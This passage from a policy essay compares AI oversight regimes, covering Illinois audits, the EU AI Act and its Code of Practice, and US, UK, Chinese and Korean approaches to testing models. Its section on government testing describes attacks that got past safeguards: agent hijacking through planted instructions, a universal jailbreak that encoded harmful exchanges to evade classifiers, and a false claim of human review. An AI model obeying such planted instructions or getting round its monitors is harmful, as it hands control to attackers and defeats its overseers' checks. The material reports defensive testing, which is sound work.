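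Illinois's 2028 deadline gives the audit market some time to develop, and few things other than a legal requirement are likely to create one. California approached the same shortage from the supply side in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 version, AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers. According to CIO Dive, the resulting framework would help businesses see which outside assessors are available. An AI governance expert it interviewed called this "the first step" toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. California would then have recognised auditors before deciding whether to make anyone hire them, whereas Illinois has required audits first. If California later revives the audit duty it dropped from SB 53, it could avoid some of the problems Illinois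 may face in 2028.

An older proposal, described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would give private bodies a much larger role. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The regulator would hold a company to those requirements, whereas an Illinois auditor checks a company against the company's own framework. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes.

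Private regulators could pay for scarce technical staff and revise their methods quickly, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. But their results would be hard to measure. A government can compare regulators by how often the models they oversee comply with dangerous requests in a standard test, but not by how many catastrophes each regulator prevented, because such events are too rare. A lenient regulator might keep its clients and a clean record for years before anyone discovered that its methods did not work.

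### The auditor's dependence on its client

The main worry about ordinary auditors is also leniency, because the company under review usually chooses and pays them. Illinois bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's results. But the developer still decides whom to hire the next year. If an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a critical report could cost it up to $15 million, even if the contract follows these rules.

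This pressure is stronger than in financial auditing because a specialist in frontier AI audits has only a handful of possible clients and might lose half its business if one leaves, while an accounting firm normally has many others. The penalties in the Illinois text fall on developers, so an auditor that overlooks a serious deviation risks its reputation but not a fine under the Act. SB 1047 would have placed obligations on auditors as well.

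Illinois could reduce auditors' dependence on the developers they audit by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from fees collected from all developers, and having a second auditor recheck some reports. The state will already collect fees from large developers to administer the law, so a shared fund would not be a large step. These changes would cost money and give officials more work, but they would address the main conflict of interest, which the law's ban on shared financial interests leaves in place.

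A different audit law, New York City's Local Law 144, shows that problems can start before an auditor is hired. The law took effect for employers in July 2023 and covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers that use one must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias, post the results publicly, and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would experience. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

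The low numbers do not show that 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, which leaves employers considerable discretion. From outside, the students could not tell either group from employers that were ignoring the requirement. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not establish whether an employer broke the law. This is arguably worse than a low compliance rate, because officials and job applicants cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

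The audits that did appear were also mostly favourable, with nearly all reporting impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not cover it, and the students would then have found no report. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

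Illinois has avoided part of this problem by basing coverage on training compute and revenue, which leave less to a company's judgement than the New York City definition does. The public list of registered developers will show who owes an audit, so journalists and the Attorney General can follow up with any company on it that posts no report. Developers must also publish unfavourable results, although redactions could hide important details. But the list will omit a developer that wrongly decides its model's training compute is below 10^26 operations, and outsiders may not catch the error because they can only estimate how much compute a company used.

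## The case for the EU design of fixed duties and an updatable code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks their models create, and the European Commission can investigate and fine those that fall short. Whether a provider has done enough is therefore a legal question. In Illinois, by contrast, auditors will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, and the law does not require them to judge whether that framework is good enough. The AI Act gives little detail on how to test or secure a model. Independent experts drafted a separate Code of Practice to provide that detail, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. This is a form of co-regulation, in which a legislature sets binding duties and a public authority works out with the industry how to meet them.

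Supporters think this gives each task to the body best placed to do it. Elected politicians should decide whether developers must control severe risks and set the maximum penalty for failing to do so, because these decisions depend on values and need democratic consent. Politicians are poorly placed to choose test methods, because a method written into law, like the hypothetical biology exam, stays compulsory after it stops being useful. The Act instead requires evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty already covers newer systems such as AI agents, and a revised Code can specify how to test them.

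The EU design also limits a company's freedom to weaken its own framework before a difficult release. The company may still change the framework, but it has to satisfy the Commission that the new version meets the Act and the Code, which the company cannot change.

The EU rules for these models come in layers, and the layers differ in who can change them.

| Layer | What it settles | Who can change it |
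|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties, powers and maximum fines | The European Parliament and the member states, through new legislation |
| Delegated acts | Compute thresholds and the required contents of documentation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Harmonised standards | Technical methods that give a presumption of compliance | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
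| Code of Practice | One accepted way to meet the duties | Drafters whom the Commission convenes; the Commission and member states then judge whether the Code is adequate |
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act's terms | The Commission |

The parts of the EU design that are easiest to change also have the least legal force. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and its *General FAQ* states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

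### What the Act requires of model providers

The Act's lightest duties apply even to models far smaller than those at the frontier. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations. The rule has exceptions, because a model above the threshold may do only one narrow task and a model below it may do many.

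Every provider of such a model has four basic duties under *Article 53* of the Act:

- to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- to give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have opted out of having their work used
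- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, since anyone who downloads a dangerous model can remove its safeguards.

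The provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Very few businesses will reach that level, and those that do have to document only their own changes, so nearly all of the burden stays with the original developers.

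The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them with a weak argument.

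The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use and how many business users it has. This power matters because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training. California has no such power over a capable model below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

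Article 55, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties for these models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
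- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

These duties are substantive, so a European provider with weak safeguards could be in breach even if it describes them accurately and follows them. A Californian developer that did the same would comply with SB 53. But the Act does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable or how many days "undue delay" allows, and the Code is meant to fill those gaps.

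### How the Code turns the duties into steps

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its working group chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The chairs and vice-chairs spent nine months drafting it through several rounds of comments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, published the full text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with their statement.

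A signatory begins with a safety framework, as it would under the Seoul commitments or SB 53, but the Code is more specific about the contents. The signatory must set risk tiers for each danger and state the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office warning before a dangerous model exists. The signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, review the framework at least every 12 months, and explain every change in a log.

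The company then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other risks and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. American state laws cover the first three in some form, but not harmful manipulation.

The Code requires the company to analyse a risk by testing the model and reviewing other evidence, such as past incidents and what rival models can do. It also calls for some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks detects only the abilities its designers thought of. The company combines this evidence into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may use numbers or words, so "probability: unlikely, impact: high" is acceptable.

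The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. It must also add a safety margin. Suppose a developer's second cyber tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, and its new model narrowly fails to do so in tests. The tests may not have revealed everything the model can do, and users may later connect it to better tools, so with a reasonable margin the developer would apply the second tier's safeguards anyway.

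If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with development, internal use or release. It must strengthen its safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The Code also requires security against outside thieves and insider threats, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, according to METR. A company can skip these security measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

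The company must justify its decision to proceed in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. The samples are a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise report a low score that resulted from a badly designed test. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days late, so officials will sometimes read the evidence after the public has started using the model.

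Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process, or the company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. That exception is realistic while so few organisations can do this work, but it could also become an excuse. The company must justify either exception in the Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to challenge it.

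The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Without these protections, an evaluator who depends on the company for access would have good reason to keep quiet about bad results.

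The Code also gives the Act's duty to report serious incidents definite deadlines. The signatory must send a first report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

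The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The reporting duty covers much more than California's list, including thefts of model weights that injure nobody. Near misses do not need a separate report, but they can require the company to update its Model Report and send the update to the AI Office.

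The EU code requires less disclosure to the public than to officials. METR notes that signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In California, anyone can read a large developer's framework, with some redactions, but officials have little power to obtain evidence beyond it. EU officials get far more evidence, but the public has to rely more on how well they use it.

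### Who signed and who did not

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Safety and Security chapter. Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed the Code. According to the website GPAI Safeguards, xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

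Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. All of the Act's duties still apply to Meta. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Meta could, for instance, use different risk tiers or a different method of estimating harm, but it would have to explain why these control the risk well enough.

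The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. For the first year, the AI Office also committed to treating signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. This added little protection, since the Commission could not fine anyone that year. The greater benefit comes later, when a company that has followed the Code can point to a method the Commission and the member states have accepted, while a company with its own method has to justify it from scratch.

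### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission can use its enforcement powers in stages. Before the Commission makes a formal demand, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If that fails, or if officials choose to skip it, *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It first did so at the end of August 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for not answering, even if its model is safe.

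If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92*. It can request access through the company's API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a breach. This power partly answers the objection that self-reporting leaves regulators dependent on what companies choose to write. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power.

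Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer its own remedy instead, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way if the AI Office behaves like other European regulators, since a negotiated remedy is quicker than a contested decision.

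The last stage is a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a developer with large investments and few sales cannot treat the fine as trivial. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

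Companies that build products on a model can also start the process. According to Mondaq, they have a statutory right to complain to the AI Office if they think the provider has broken the rules. Because they work with the model every day, they may notice missing documentation or failing safeguards before an official does.

Providers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period spares companies from reconstructing records they never kept, but it also means that for two years a company may lawfully offer an old model with less documentation than a new and possibly safer one. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the Commission's powers over model providers still began on schedule.

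All of this depends on the AI Office having enough experts. If fifteen providers each updated one Model Report every six months, the Office would receive 30 long technical documents a year, in addition to reports on new models and incidents. The Code's chairs wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with a team that approaches experts directly and offers salaries that are unusually high for government. Hiring is difficult because the people best able to find mistakes in a Model Report can usually earn far more at the companies that write them.

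### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has adopted a similar structure with much weaker penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and gives companies extra duties when they supply AI for sensitive purposes such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government sets the threshold by decree, currently at 10^26 operations, so it can change the number without returning to parliament.

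The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government can fine a developer that neglects its risk assessment only if the developer then disobeys a corrective order. Officials said they would not impose fines for at least the first year, so there is not yet any evidence from this law on whether such small penalties work.

Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. It makes promoting AI a national policy, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan that policy, and asks businesses to cooperate. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply with their own penalties.

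| | EU rules for general-purpose models | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for safety duties | 10^25, plus designation | 10^26 | None |
| Duties for the most capable models | Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure | Assess and reduce risks, respond to incidents | General duty to cooperate |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won | None |
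| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The government, by decree | Not applicable |

The comparison suggests that co-regulation needs more than an updatable rule to work. South Korea can revise its threshold as easily as the EU can, but a large foreign developer would lose almost nothing by ignoring a Korean order and paying the fine. It might obey anyway to keep good relations with the government or protect its reputation, but those are the same pressures that lead companies to keep voluntary promises. Japan relies on them openly, and its companies have a strong tradition of following official guidance, though American developers may be less responsive to it.

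### Whether the Code goes further than the law

Meta's objection has some basis in the text. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations, whereas the Code normally calls for them. The Code also describes how a company's board and executives should divide responsibility for risk, and asks companies to describe in general terms how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. None of this appears in Article 55. Critics can argue that the legislature would have required outside evaluation if it had wanted it, and that unelected experts should not add it afterwards.

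Defenders reply that nobody has to sign the Code. A fine under Article 101 for breaking the rules requires an infringement of the Act, and a signatory that breaks a promise in the Code but still meets its duties under Article 55 has not committed one. The Commission must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

This reply is legally correct but understates the practical pressure to sign. A provider that hires no outside evaluator must justify its method to officials who have already declared the Code, which includes outside evaluation, adequate. It may reasonably fear more questions and a longer investigation than a signatory would face. Some companies will therefore sign mainly to avoid having to defend another method, and the Code's extra measures will affect them much as binding rules would.

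The Act's wording gives the drafters considerable room. A duty to use methods that reflect the state of the art can reasonably include outside testing if careful developers already use it. It is less clear whether the wording supports the Code's rules on development. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Whether the Act covers models still in testing became a practical dispute during the agent incidents of 2026, and only the Court of Justice can finally resolve it.

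### Whether the Code only restates existing practice

Another criticism is that the companies were already doing what the Code asks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports published with new models. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. If the leading developers had already adopted the Code's main ideas, signing it might change little beyond their documentation.

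The study supports a narrower conclusion because it examined a draft rather than the final Code, and a relevant passage may be much weaker than the measure it resembles. For example, a company's statement that it "works with external experts" is relevant to outside evaluation but doesn't commit the company to letting anyone test its next model. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. Even where the study found five companies with relevant passages, most of the others may have said nothing, and a uniform rule matters most for those that said nothing.

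METR's comparison of company frameworks also shows that voluntary practice was uneven. Several frameworks did not specify when the company would stop developing a model or did not commit to testing its full abilities. The Code requires signatories to address both, which is more than some companies had been willing to promise in public. Some of these companies may not have been subject to the Code's safety chapter, so the gaps do not show that anyone broke its rules.

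The Code can go beyond the wording of the Act and still resemble what the best companies were already doing. That would be a reasonable aim for a first version. Rules based on existing practice are easier to defend as feasible, because a developer that has already done something can't easily claim it is impossible. Such rules would mainly keep careful companies from abandoning expensive safeguards and make less careful ones adopt them.

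The Code can do more than this only if its drafters raise its requirements as the science improves. The chairs asked the Commission to announce, when it published the Code, a procedure for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency changes in very rare cases. A two-year cycle is slow compared with how fast the models change, yet it gives companies little time to hire evaluators, build secure facilities and train staff to meet a new requirement. The Code's references to "state-of-the-art" methods partly make up for the slow cycle by requiring signatories to keep improving between reviews, but they also leave companies and officials to argue about which methods currently qualify.

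## The case for government testing or permission before release

Under the EU's rules, a developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release, and the Commission can test or restrict the model afterwards. Large developers already test their own models, but supporters of a stronger design want officials to test them too before the public can use them, and some want release to require official permission.

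The case for checking models before release is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. A company can switch off a chatbot within hours, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen that the chatbot has already given to someone. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies either. Suppose one new model in 50 has a flaw that would lead to $50 billion of harm, and a government test would find the flaw half the time. Testing would then prevent an average of $500 million of harm per model, which would justify the delay if it cost less than that. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the disagreement over testing comes from different guesses about them.

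Supporters also argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. Competition gives a company a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably, even if its staff are honest. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create.

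These comparisons are weak in some respects. Drug regulators review trials of a fixed substance for a stated condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer may update it every few weeks. In aviation, the US regulator delegates much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two 737 MAX crashes. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* offers cars as another model, because the US government crash-tests them with dummies inside and publishes the results. But US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so the example supports public testing more than requiring permission before release.

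### Whether officials can test well enough

Critics object that the tests are not ready to be used to decide whether a company may release a product. Taylor (2026) says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. He helped establish the American government's testing centre and now runs an AI company. He wants public, standardised testing tools, which would make it easier for outsiders to challenge a government's verdict.

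FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent test that Scale AI developed with the US centre. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best at roughly 67 per cent. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. These findings are useful, but officials would still have to decide what score should block a release, and a high score does not show how much a novice could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.

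Errors do more harm when officials can refuse permission. Suppose a government tests 20 models a year, one of them dangerous. Its test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the government would block 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70 per cent of the models it blocked would be safe. A second, more careful test could reduce these errors, but it would need more time and experts.

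Those experts are scarce, particularly in Washington. According to América TeVé, the US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By November the centre had no permanent head. It had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

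A single approval would also miss changes after release. Users connect models to new tools, developers update them, and attackers find ways around safeguards that held during testing. Customers could then trust an old certificate for a system that has changed considerably since officials examined it. A government could test models repeatedly and require a new check after major changes, though it would have to define which changes count as major.

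Governments have tried several versions of the idea, with different powers to stop a release.

| Variant | What the government does | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US testing agreements | Tests models to which developers give it access | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Examines certain models for up to 30 days if developers volunteer | No |
| China's filing system | Reviews a provider's security assessment before a public service opens | Yes |
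| US export-control directive of June 2026 | Requires a licence before foreign nationals may use two named models | Yes, for those users |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Would have let the Attorney General sue over an unreasonably risky release | Through a court |

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under agreements with developers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. CAISI's agreements focus on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

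The clearest American result comes from tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new security flaws in it. The testers first thought an attacker could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions that an AI agent mistakes for its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

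This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product, but weaker evidence for a check before release. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the system, but its later attacks targeted the version already on the market. A regulator that approved the product at launch and then stopped testing it might have missed both flaws.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI came closer to a pre-release check. From May 2025 its testers tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in July and August. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of the usual restrictions removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing product settings, correcting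 how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content.

In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it made a larger change, restructuring its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attack. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request. It encoded harmful exchanges to hide them from Anthropic's classifiers. The testers also found that they could bypass an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content, a flaw Anthropic then patched.

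Both accounts come from the companies that did the repairs, and both make the partnerships look successful. Still, they describe specific flaws and changes, which makes them more credible than a general statement that testing improved safety. Neither describes a government test that delayed or stopped a launch, and neither shows that a criminal would otherwise have used one of the flaws. OpenAI notes that UK AISI had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so attackers might not have found some of the flaws. It also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many warnings, and OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

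Deep access was important to these results, and under a voluntary agreement the developer decides how much to give. A less cooperative company could offer only a finished chatbot a few days before launch and still truthfully say that a government had tested it. Deep access also creates risks. In August 2026, after UK AISI reported an issue during a routine cyber evaluation, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including when testers may have internet access or lowered safeguards.

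Developers can use private test findings to fix their products, but customers and legislators cannot tell whether they did. América TeVé reports that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order gives officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

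Under the order, developers may ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access, so a developer could offer a few days and still take part.

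A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

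This is a much narrower check than supporters of permission want. Coverage depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful with biology but poor at hacking might not qualify. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement if the developer consented. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that the framework drawn up under the order excludes open models and doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities required for coverage. Excluding open models is a serious gap, because a check before release is most valuable when a model can't be withdrawn afterward.

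The administration finished the framework by 3 August, and companies at a White House meeting the next day agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework itself.

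Testers have a good reason to keep their questions secret. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so their scores stop measuring real ability. This does not justify hiding which companies take part, how long officials have access, or what happens after a bad result. Without those facts, outsiders can confirm that the government created a process and companies accepted it, but they cannot check whether it improved security.

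### China's security assessment and filing

China requires an official review before many public AI services can launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can run a powerful model internally without filing.

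The provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It then submits the assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the material and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also questioning companies' models directly. The process is legally a filing but works much like a licence, because a provider should not open the service until the regulator accepts the filing. Companies that build an application on a model already on the register generally follow a simpler local procedure.

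A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, gives the tests in detail. A national standard of 2025, GB/T 45654, builds on it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Its main numerical requirements are:

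- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Reviewers who check a sample of at least 1,000 answers must find at least 90 per cent acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate questions, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

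These tests are more concrete than most Western safety frameworks, and an official can check the results without interpreting words such as "significant". But they mainly measure what a chatbot says. The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A 90 per cent pass rate would also be far too low for such dangers, because a model that gave usable weapons instructions one time in ten could be catastrophic.

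China's Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The register has grown since. A country can therefore require a filing before launch and still have hundreds of services on the market. These counts don't include applications that officials refused or companies that never applied because they expected to fail, and they don't measure how long companies waited.

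Some evidence suggests that the content rules affect what the models say. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions much more often than models from elsewhere. The filing rules are a likely cause, though Chinese training data and older censorship laws may also contribute. The evidence on severe misuse is less favourable. In a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI reported that the most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. CAISI works for a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights on its own servers rather than the filtered chatbot that Chinese users see. The result still suggests that China's system gives little protection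 once the weights are public.

### The directive against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his voluntary order, the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company had to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The limit on licensing in Trump's order applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it did not stop the department from using powers under another law.

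Neither the order nor its legal basis was public at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials regularly send such "is-informed" letters about chip exports to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that Anthropic received an is-informed letter.

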